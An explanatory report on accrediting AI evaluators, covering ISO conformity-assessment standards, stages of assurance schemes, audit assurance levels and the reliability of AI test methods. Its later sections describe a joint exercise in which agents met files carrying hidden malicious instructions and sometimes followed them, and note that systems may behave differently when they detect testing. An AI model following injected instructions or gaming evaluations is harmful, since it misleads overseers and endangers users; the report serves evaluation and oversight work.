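# Accrediting AI evaluators, and setting standards before evaluation schemes exist

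## How accreditation works, and when a scheme counts as operating

Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial in a named kind of testing, inspection or certification that it does for others. Laboratories that analyse drinking water hold accreditation, and so do firms that audit factories against quality standards. The finding is about the laboratory or firm, not the water or factory it checks.

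Outside organisations, generally called evaluators, now test AI systems and audit the companies that build them, sometimes for the company and sometimes for a government. In most places anyone may set up as an evaluator. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) described firms racing to advertise AI audits in a possible "wild west", but the text came from BSI, a British certification company that sells accredited audits and benefits when unaccredited auditors look unreliable.

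The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore have all begun to work out how to identify good AI evaluators. An evaluation scheme is the full set of rules for one kind of assessment. The rules cover what the evaluator examines, which methods and criteria apply, and what statement results. For much of AI, schemes do not exist yet, and people disagree about whether anyone can usefully set minimum standards for evaluators before then.

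### The chain of trust

Suppose a company makes an electronic control unit for cars. Its customers want to know that the unit will keep working when someone uses a radio transmitter beside it, so the company sends a sample to a laboratory such as LGAI Technological Center in Bellaterra, Spain. In one kind of test, the laboratory beams radio waves at the unit in a shielded room lined with radio-absorbing material. In another, it uses a clamp to induce a current in the unit's cables. Engineers watch for faults and write a report.

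The car maker that receives that report did not see the test and may not have the expertise to judge it. It can look up the laboratory's accreditation, which is from an American accreditation body, A2LA. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) lists the covered tests over eight pages, method by method and in places down to the edition of the standard. The accreditation runs until 30 June 2028. It does not cover a method missing from those pages, even if the laboratory performs that method well. An evaluator that advertises itself as "accredited" without naming the scope therefore leaves customers unable to tell which of its tests are covered.

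Accreditation bodies check each other. SECO's *The accreditation network*, the Swiss government's account of the system, describes three tiers. Most countries have a national accreditation body, the national bodies belong to regional groups, and a single global organisation sits above the groups. Within each region, teams of experts examine every member's competence, independence and compliance with standards. According to UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, this peer evaluation is based on ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for running an accreditation body. The regional groups also undergo peer evaluation, every four years in Europe's case, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*.

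The global organisation is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) on 1 January 2026, according to its *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). That month it had 126 accreditation bodies as full members. Those that pass peer evaluation sign its Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, agreeing to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in South Korea can then accept a Swiss test report without paying for a second test. ILAC's *Facts & Figures* counts over 114,600 laboratories and over 15,600 inspection bodies that signatories accredited in 2024.

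The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards, many of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but it does not accredit or certify. National accreditation bodies apply ISO's standards to evaluators, and peer evaluators check whether the national bodies apply them consistently.

Accreditation is weakest at the top, where only other accreditors check the accreditors. They share an interest in strictness, because one lax accreditor devalues everyone's mark, but also in not embarrassing one another.

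Recognition is also granted separately for different kinds of accreditation work. Lithuania's accreditation agency gained recognition on 19 January 2018 for accrediting testing laboratories, but only on 12 July 2019 for accrediting certifiers of management systems, according to its signature sheet to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement*. Members decide whether to add new subjects. IAF (2025) reported a letter ballot that added compliance management systems, meaning a company's internal arrangements for meeting its legal and other obligations.

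Several accreditation bodies now cover AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures by which an organisation governs its own AI work, under a 2023 standard called ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate of this kind covers the organisation's management, not how any particular model behaves. APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific regional group, includes AI management systems among its recognised scopes as of September 2025. The American accreditation body ANAB accredits certifiers for the same work, but ANAB's *International Recognition* does not list AI management systems among ANAB's recognised scopes. Certificates from those certifiers may be sound, but a foreign buyer who relies on the international arrangement should first check whether it covers them.

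### Testing, inspection, certification, accreditation

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) defines these terms. The umbrella term, conformity assessment, means any demonstration that something meets stated requirements.

Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. A laboratory that finds the field strength at which a control unit fails is testing it, and the result can be just a number, with no decision about whether the unit passes. Inspection means examining a thing and deciding whether it meets requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. An electrician who checks a newly installed switchboard and passes or fails it is inspecting it.

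Certification is a statement by an independent third party that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. "Third party" is strict here. The certifier must be independent of whoever provides the thing and must have no interest in it as a user. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control is, in ISO's terms, still doing first-party work. Accreditation is also a third-party statement, but about an evaluator: that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. (A2LA prints a "certificate number" on its accreditations, which does not help.)

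In AI, testing might mean measuring how often a model gives usable help with a cyberattack across a fixed set of tasks. Certification would also require a written standard for what result is good enough.

### Five forms of approval

Accreditation is a finding and does not give permission. According to ISO, the assurance in a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. An accreditation body's authority need not come from the state. ISO's list of possible sources includes contracts, market acceptance and the owner of a scheme. Legal permission has to come from someone with legal power, and laws use several words for that permission.

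| Form | Who grants it | What the evaluator may then do | What it proves about the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Issue results as an accredited evaluator, within its scope | An outside body examined its competence, impartiality and consistency for that scope |
| Licence | A public authority | Do work that the law closes to everyone without a licence | It met the licensing conditions, which may or may not include a test of competence |
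| Designation | A public authority | Carry out a particular official task, with results that the law recognises | The authority selected it; the weight of that depends on the checks behind the choice |
| Notification | An EU member state, by reporting the evaluator to the European Commission | Act as a notified body, making the assessments that an EU law requires | A national authority judged that it met that law's requirements |
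| Registration | Whoever keeps the register | Appear on an official list, which the law sometimes makes a condition of trading | It exists and supplied the required details; usually nothing about competence |

Authorities can combine these forms. A ministry short of technical staff can require accreditation as proof of competence and then designate whoever holds it, so the accreditor does the examining and the ministry gives the approval legal force. The term a statute uses can be misleading, so it is more useful to ask what the authority checked and what an unapproved competitor may still do. A "registration" that depends on passing an examination is effectively a licence, while a "designation" granted on receipt of a form is little more than registration.

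Approval can directly shrink the supply of evaluators only if it shuts out those who lack it. The US agency NTIA warned in its 2024 report on AI accountability that credentials that are too stringent or too concentrated could do this. It also saw a risk that lower standards would bring in more auditors but make the audits worse.

### Who evaluates AI today

Four kinds of organisation do most AI evaluation. Specialist non-profits such as METR measure what the most capable models can do. Government institutes also test models, and the best known is the UK AI Security Institute. Testing and certification companies such as BSI, Intertek and LRQA worked in older industries before AI, and they mainly certify management systems. Accounting firms have long audited under independence rules. Their American professional body told NTIA that AI auditors should face licensing and peer review, much as accountants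 do.

Government institutes have expertise but, for the most part, no power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covered jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, meaning no company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. It found that almost none of the evaluation bodies governments had set up there had authority to act on their findings, and that only the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models are developed.

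Some evaluators belong to companies with a stake in the technology. In June 2026 ANAB accredited an inspection laboratory run by the chip maker NVIDIA, as ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) announced. The laboratory assesses robots and other physical AI systems that companies develop with NVIDIA's Halos safety products. ANSI, which owns ANAB, called this independent assurance. The systems are other companies' products, but NVIDIA has an interest in their success, and a buyer would want to know about that relationship as well as the accreditation.

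### Six stages of a scheme

AI assurance schemes are announced well before they work. A scheme passes through six stages between its first press release and doing its job, and each stage needs its own evidence.

1. *Announced.* A body with the power to run or order the scheme has published its decision to do so, in an enacted law, an official notice or an accreditor's launch statement. A bill, a consultation or a think tank's proposal is not enough.
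2. *Criteria published.* A final, dated document sets out what an evaluator must satisfy for this kind of work. Drafts do not count. A general standard for all laboratories or all certifiers counts only if the approving body has stated that it suffices for this scope.
3. *Applications open.* The approving body accepts formal applications, and a form, portal or notice shows from what date. A call for expressions of interest falls short.
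4. *First evaluators approved.* The approving body's register or own announcement names at least one evaluator, with its scope and date. "In process" does not count, and neither does approval for some other scope.
5. *First assessments issued.* An approved evaluator has issued a report or certificate to a real client, within its scope and after its approval. Practice runs in a pilot do not count.
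6. *Results relied on.* A law in force, a regulator's rule, a tender or a contract attaches some consequence to the result, and at least one issued result has satisfied it.

A scheme is at the highest stage for which evidence exists, and any earlier stage without evidence is reported as a gap. Schemes can also move back, because approving bodies may suspend or withdraw an evaluator's approval. If a scheme's only evaluator loses approval, the scheme returns to stage three.

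People most often assume that the sixth stage has already happened. Global ACI offers regulators a model clause that requires results from evaluators whose accreditor has signed the recognition arrangement, for a named standard and scope. A regulator who copies the clause into a binding rule gives accredited results legal weight. Until a regulator does this for a particular scheme, the clause is not evidence that the scheme's results have legal weight.

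The British scheme for certifying AI management systems has gone through most of this process. UKAS's *Development of New Areas of Accreditation* (2021) says that UKAS takes up a proposal only if, among other things, interested parties have developed the approach, the evaluation criteria meet appropriate technical standards and accreditation would serve the public interest. In July 2024, BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reported that six certifiers were applying to join a pilot, while UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* gave the number as eight. UKAS was still working out the competence criteria for its own assessment teams. ISO/IEC 42006, the specific standard for certifiers in this field, was first published in July 2025 (ISO 2025, title page), after applications had opened.

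During 2025, while the scheme was still at stage three, UKAS named seven certifiers as nearing completion, with twelve more behind them. The scheme reached stage four when UKAS granted the first accreditation to BSI, after assessing its technical capability and management system during and after the pilot. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November. UKAS has since closed the pilot and now handles applications routinely.

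One recent certificate may meet stage five. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) describes a certificate that BSI presented to a British AI company in the defence sector on 22 April 2026. However, BSI also holds Dutch accreditation for the same work, so whether the certificate counts towards the British scheme depends on whose accreditation mark it bears. For stage six, UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* presents accredited certification as a way to show customers and regulators that someone competent has checked, but this only states the purpose of certification. Evidence for stage six would be a tender or rule that requires the certificate, and a certificate that met the requirement.

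Other accreditors also started early. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, eighteen months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, and ANSI later counted 15 certifiers that had applied. ANAB now includes the new standard in its requirements. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened applications on 17 February 2025, five months before the standard was published (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). These bodies already had two standards to work from. A general standard for certifiers of management systems had been in place since 2015, and the standard that their clients would have to meet had already been published.

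## Deciding what the evaluator will attest

Certifiers of AI management systems started with a fixed statement to attest, that an organisation conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. For most other AI evaluations, the scheme's designers still have to choose the statement. They should do this first, because the statement determines which accreditation standard applies. A laboratory that reports a measurement works under ISO/IEC 17025, while a certifier that declares a product compliant works under ISO/IEC 17065, and accreditation for one does not cover the other. Designers who pick the accreditation standard first may get competent evaluators whose statements do not cover what buyers or regulators want to know.

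### A measured result

ISO/IEC 17025 is the laboratory standard that covers the Spanish laboratory's tests on car parts. To test an AI system, a laboratory might send it a fixed set of prompts, score the replies by written rules and report the score. The report must identify the method and the item tested, and state that the results relate only to that item. If the developer later changes the model, the results still apply only to the old version. The laboratory can turn the score into a pass or fail only if the client or a scheme sets a limit.

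Accredited work of this kind exists where laboratories can follow published test methods. In May 2026 the French accreditation body, COFRAC, accredited CLR Labs for biometric tests that include face-recognition performance, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. Accreditation is harder for chatbots because the common method for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (trying to make a system misbehave) was still a proposal in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory may validate its own method instead of waiting for a published one, but the accreditation body must then judge whether that validation is sound.

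A laboratory's name is a poor guide to what it is accredited to test. The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility at the Polish research institute NASK gained accreditation in June 2026, but the accreditation covers security tests on internet-connected consumer products, according to NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a programme in Singapore specifically for firms that test AI systems.

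### A product that meets requirements

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier examines a product, process or service and decides whether it meets every requirement of a named scheme. The certifier may rely on test reports, design documents and repeat checks after the first certificate. The buyer receives a pass decision rather than a measurement. The certificate does not cover anything the requirements leave out, or later versions unless the scheme has rules for changes.

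For AI, whoever writes the scheme must also decide what counts as the product. A chatbot consists of a model plus filters, standing instructions and connections to other software. Faults can arise from how these parts work together, so a certifier who tested only the model would have little basis for certifying the chatbot. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which over 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. The paper's own review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with audits of whole systems. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one.

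Whoever writes the scheme also has to set the pass mark. In ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO (2025) anticipates product schemes for AI and allows their certifiers to use an existing management-system certificate to avoid duplicate checks. Inspection can come before certification because it does not need such exact requirements. The NVIDIA robotics laboratory is accredited under the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, and ANAB (2026) described the laboratory's work as a foundation for future certification.

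### A management system that meets a standard

Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and also under ISO/IEC 42006 for AI. They read policies, interview staff and look through records. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), a certificate demonstrates that the system meets the standard's requirements, that the organisation has implemented it, and that it can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives. Auditors work from samples, and according to a note in the standard, an audit does not guarantee full conformity.

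Under the rules for AI, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. It must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. This statement lists the controls the organisation has chosen to apply. Before the audit, the client must report any material that it will not show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it can audit adequately without that material, the client can earn a valid certificate without showing the auditors its source code. Otherwise, the audit does not go ahead.

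Accredited AI work is furthest along in certifying management systems. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had added American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones. JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* reports that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand has approved its first certifier of these systems, Intertek SAI Global. This head start is probably due more to the existing supply of management-system auditors than to any judgement that management is the most important thing to check.

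### A developer's claim that someone has checked

Under ISO/IEC 17029, the evaluator starts from the client's claim. BBSQ's *DBNS ISO/IEC 17029:2019* (2022), a Bahamian draft whose text is identical to the international standard, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. Validation confirms that a claim about the future is plausible, by examining the assumptions, limitations and methods behind it. The evaluator may check data, redo calculations, visit sites and interview people. Unlike a laboratory, it does not characterise a product, and unlike a certifier, it does not attest conformity for a set period.

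This suits AI developers, who publish many claims about their own safety work, but it has three weaknesses. The client writes the claim, so it can choose one that is true but unimportant. The detailed rules come from a separate "programme", which can be a law or a standard but can also be just an agreement between the evaluator and its client. And ISO/IEC 17029 is open to in-house bodies and customers as well as independent bodies, so a claim can be "verified under ISO/IEC 17029" without an outsider having checked it.

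The standard lists greenhouse-gas emissions and environmental reports as current uses and AI as a potential one. ISO reviewed the standard (ISO, 2019) in 2025 and confirmed it as current. Anyone offered an accredited verification of an AI claim should ask for the scope of the accreditation and the name of the programme.

### An accountant's opinion

Accountants have a standard, the International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000, for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. The accountant compares a subject, such as a company's description of its safety controls, with stated criteria. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the description is right in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests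 a material error. Neither kind of assurance covers matters outside the criteria or the period examined.

Accreditation bodies play no part in this. The accountant's standing comes from professional membership, an ethics code and quality rules for the firm, so a law that requires an "accredited" evaluator would exclude these opinions unless it made an exception. Some accounting firms have also gained accreditation to certify against ISO standards. Aprio, an accounting and advisory firm, did so for ISO/IEC 42001, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

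Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also adapted a report template from business accounting for AI. Their process adds interview questions for everyone involved in a system and a rubric for scoring it. They tried it on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that the process is usable, but both tools are far simpler to examine than a frontier model.

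### How closely the evaluator looked

Two evaluators can sign the same statement after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, so that readers can tell the difference. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
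|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Several model versions through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information about the audited system; interviews with key staff | Already, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across teams | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
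| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

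At AAL-1, the evaluator accepts most of the company's claims without checking them. It can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, but it can miss those that need skilled prompting, and it cannot detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the evaluator reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses. That would expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a hidden training run or sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 would catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even when the company is actively trying to cheat.

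Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing, but they are candid about what each level misses.

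The AALs describe the depth of the evidence and are not accreditation standards, although the proposal assumes accredited evaluators from AAL-2 upwards. A measurement, a verified claim or an accountant's opinion could each rest on shallow or deep access. The term "limited assurance" needs particular care because it appears in both accounting and the AAL scale. The paper acknowledges that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

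### One chatbot, five statements

In this invented example, a company wants to show that its chatbot will not help anyone make a chemical weapon. No evaluator could honestly attest to that, because the claim covers every user, every way of asking and every future version. Each route allows a narrower claim.

- Measured result: "From 2 to 6 November we sent the 1,200 prompts in test set C to version 4.1 of the chatbot, with its public filters on. No reply met the test set's definition of useful help."
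- Product certificate: "Version 4.1 of the chatbot meets the chemical-misuse requirements of scheme D, first edition."
- Management-system certificate: "The company's management system for developing and operating the chatbot conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023."
- Verified claim: "The company states that it tested version 4.1 for chemical misuse before release and that the result was within its release limit. This statement is free from material misstatement."
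- Accountant's limited assurance: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's chemical-misuse controls did not operate as described from January to June."

The laboratory's statement is the only one that directly describes what the chatbot did, but it is weaker than it looks. If the 1,200 prompts are a random sample of the requests that malicious users send, a test with no failures is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate *p* of up to about 0.25%, or one request in 400 (from (1 − *p*)^1200 = 0.05). A persistent user could try 400 requests. Attackers also look for weak spots instead of asking at random, so their success rate could be higher than 0.25%.

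The test also covers only one version in one configuration. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a company's overall risk from one part of it. The laboratory's statement would remain true even if the company ran a custom version with looser filters for a business customer, ran an internal version with no filters, or connected the public chatbot to a new tool a week after the test.

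The value of the product certificate depends on what scheme D requires. If the scheme sets a strict limit and requires testing of the whole chatbot and a new check after each significant change, the certificate is the most useful of the five to a buyer who cannot read test reports. If the scheme requires only that the company have a filter, the certificate means very little, although its wording would be the same.

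The management-system certificate gives the least information about the chatbot's behaviour. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers. One company could aim for none in its tests, another could accept one in a hundred, and both could earn the certificate if they ran a sound process around their own target. Auditors may look at records of chemical-misuse tests if their sample includes them, but they need not repeat the tests. ISO requires each auditor to have at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. That background is reasonable for auditing an organisation, but not for judging whether an answer would help someone synthesise a nerve agent.

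Management-system certification also runs in three-year cycles with surveillance audits in between, so a company may replace its model several times in one cycle and stay certified. The best argument for the certificate is that management matters most when models change. A test result goes out of date at the next update, while a company with a working process should test again and fix what it finds. That is plausible, but the certificate does not prove it. Kim and colleagues assessed both process and outcomes because each gives an incomplete signal, and they did not try to show that a better process causes better results.

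The verified claim and the accountant's opinion can show that the company kept its own promises, but not that the release limit was low enough. Both could be valuable alongside a test. A laboratory could test version 4.1, and a verifier could then confirm the company's claim that the public has been using version 4.1, with the same filters, since a given date. ISO/IEC 17029 allows the verifier to use the test report as evidence, but not to treat it as the claim. The company could then publish two narrow but relevant statements, which it would need to renew after each change to the chatbot.

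A scheme's designers can choose by starting from what the person relying on the statement needs to know.

| What the reader needs to know | Statement and standard | What it leaves open | Accredited AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| How this version behaved in a defined test | Measured result, ISO/IEC 17025 | Other versions, other prompts, and whether the result is good enough | Yes for biometrics; a common method for generative AI was still a proposal in April 2026 |
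| Whether this product passes fixed requirements | Product certificate, ISO/IEC 17065 | Whatever the requirements omit, and later versions unless the scheme covers them | Depends on a scheme with written requirements and a pass mark |
| Whether the company runs an organised process for AI risks | Management-system certificate, ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | How any model behaves | Yes, in several countries |
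| Whether something the developer said is true, or plausible | Verified or validated claim, ISO/IEC 17029 | Whether the developer made the claim that matters | The standard names AI as a potential use |
| Whether a company's description of its controls holds up, at a stated level of confidence | Accountant's opinion, ISAE 3000 | Anything outside the criteria and the period | Not applicable: professional rules take the place of accreditation |

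## Judging whether the test methods are ready

A laboratory that wants accreditation for testing chatbots has to convince an accreditation body that its method works. Assessors can check staff records and complaints procedures at an AI laboratory much as they would at a water-testing laboratory. The method is harder to judge, because for many AI tests nobody knows how much the result would differ if another competent laboratory ran the same test.

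### Five properties of a usable test

A method is fit to accredit against if it has all of these:

- *Validity*: the test measures the thing that the final statement is about. This includes construct validity, meaning that the tasks capture the intended ability or behaviour, and external validity, meaning that the results carry over to real conditions.
- *Repeatability*: one laboratory gets nearly the same result when it repeats the same procedure on the same system.
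- *Reproducibility*: different laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, get nearly the same result on the same system.
- *Stated uncertainty*: the laboratory gives a range around its result and explains which sources of error the range covers.
- *Resistance to recognition and gaming*: the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and cannot score well without doing the task.

Laboratories that test physical products need most of this too, although a car's control unit does not normally behave better because it detects that it is being tested. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires some of these properties. Developers' evaluations must demonstrate external validity, reproducibility and internal validity (that the result is not caused by a flaw in the test), according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,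 Evaluation and Science. The network links government AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU.

### Whether the tasks match the claim

Eight of those countries' institutes and the European Commission ran into a validity problem when they jointly tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks openly asked for something criminal. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

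The institutes recorded a pass or a fail for each task, but a pass could mean refusing a harmful request, ignoring a hidden instruction or finishing a harmless job safely, depending on the kind of task. An agent that could not use its tools on a harmless request also failed, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. The overall pass rate therefore mixed safety with competence. The French team found it "extremely difficult to interpret" and advised reporting each kind of task separately.

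The Canadian team found the same confusion in its Farsi results. On the leakage tasks, the smaller agent's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The team saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi and thought the agent probably passed more often because it was worse at following malicious instructions in that language. It expected both models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. Even a perfectly measured Farsi pass rate could therefore mislead a reader who took it as a measure of caution.

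Tests of ability have validity problems as well. The best-known measure of agents' abilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 models on 228 software tasks, without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

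Applying the result to ordinary work is harder still. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded alone on an estimated 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The METR and OpenAI figures could both be correct, because OpenAI estimated the human time for messy internal tasks, while METR mostly timed people on a fixed set. Naam therefore goes too far in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by taking such gaps as proof that horizon charts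 badly mislead people about current AI. Still, a buyer should not read 27 hours as a prediction about office work.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can score, and the network warns that automating scoring can push them towards whatever abilities are easy to score. METR tried to correct for this in its November report by adding tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models did reach "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. These tasks may come closer to the real question,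 but so far their results are verbal grades, which a laboratory cannot give a meaningful margin of error.

### Repeating a test in one laboratory

Chatbots and agents give different answers to the same question at different times. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the network notes that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests on its computers.

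The joint exercise included a second set of tests, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which two openly released models each attempted every hacking puzzle ten times. Of the 79 puzzles in one set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. The list of solved puzzles would therefore have differed noticeably from one run of the set to the next. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

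If an evaluator uses *T* tasks and makes *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly *B*/*T* + *W*/(*Tk*), where *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* the variance between attempts at the same task. The levelling off occurs because more attempts shrink only the second term. If *B* and *W* are equal, going from one attempt to five cuts the variance by 40%, but going from five to ten cuts it by only another 8%. To reduce the variance much further, the evaluator needs more tasks.

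Laboratories will understate their uncertainty if they treat correlated attempts at the same prompt as independent trials. Suppose a laboratory records 50 failures in 200 trials. If the trials are independent, the failure rate is 25%, plus or minus 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the trials are 20 prompts tried ten times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same prompt is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 36 independent trials, and the margin grows to about 14 points.

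Statistical models can separate the two kinds of variation. The US standards agency NIST demonstrated one family, generalised linear mixed models, in its publication AI 800-3, using results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each question is and how accurate an AI model would be on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. NIST found that in many cases the method quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

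Even a careful organisation can get different results when it repeats its own work. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons after expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and a small share to new computing infrastructure. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had finished so many of the tasks that few were left that could be used to find its limit.

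Stated intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR's original analysis treated the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for error in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Evaluators who use one method consistently can therefore often estimate how fast models are improving more confidently than how good any one model is.

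### What changed the results in the joint exercise

The joint exercise is the best public evidence on what makes AI test results differ, although its design did not allow it to measure reproducibility between laboratories. For the fraud and leakage tasks, Singapore ran all the main tests and the other institutes helped to translate tasks and grade results. For the hacking puzzles, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office started from a common set-up and each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of each setting.

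| What varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | The largest effect on success in the hacking tests; both models did far worse on one puzzle set than on the other |
| Temperature | One model's success fell at higher settings, and the other's hardly moved |
| Limit on the text a model may process (2.5 or 5 million tokens, which are word fragments) | Almost no extra successes from the higher limit |
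| Wording of the agent's instructions, or removal of one tool | No significant effect |
| A judge model in place of human graders | Pass-or-fail verdicts differed on 15–36% of tasks for one judge and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language |
| Faults in the simulated computers | Agents met them in 13–40% of the puzzles they failed |

A written protocol needs more detail than people expect, including the settings that can change the effect of temperature. The two models in the hacking tests had different settings for how many candidate words they could choose between, which probably made one of them less sensitive to temperature. Two laboratories that both report "temperature 1.0" could therefore be running different tests. The write-up is also inconsistent about which model was sensitive to temperature. It is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the key findings.

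The grading differences matter most for accreditation. Judge models are popular because people cannot read thousands of transcripts, but in this exercise they were usually more lenient than human graders. Judge models typically passed an agent that had begun a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, while human graders counted this partial compliance as a failure. The human graders also disagreed with each other about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and some were readier than others to mark a run as impossible to assess. For one agent, the Canadian team reported an English pass rate of 57.1% and the French team reported 60%.

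Some of these differences cancel out. A judge that wrongly passes ten runs and wrongly fails ten others does not change the pass rate. But one judge disagreed with people on 22% of runs in Farsi, and on the Farsi leakage tasks it was too lenient in two-thirds of its disagreements. If both figures applied to the same set of runs, the reported pass rate would be about 7 points too high, and running more trials would not correct it.

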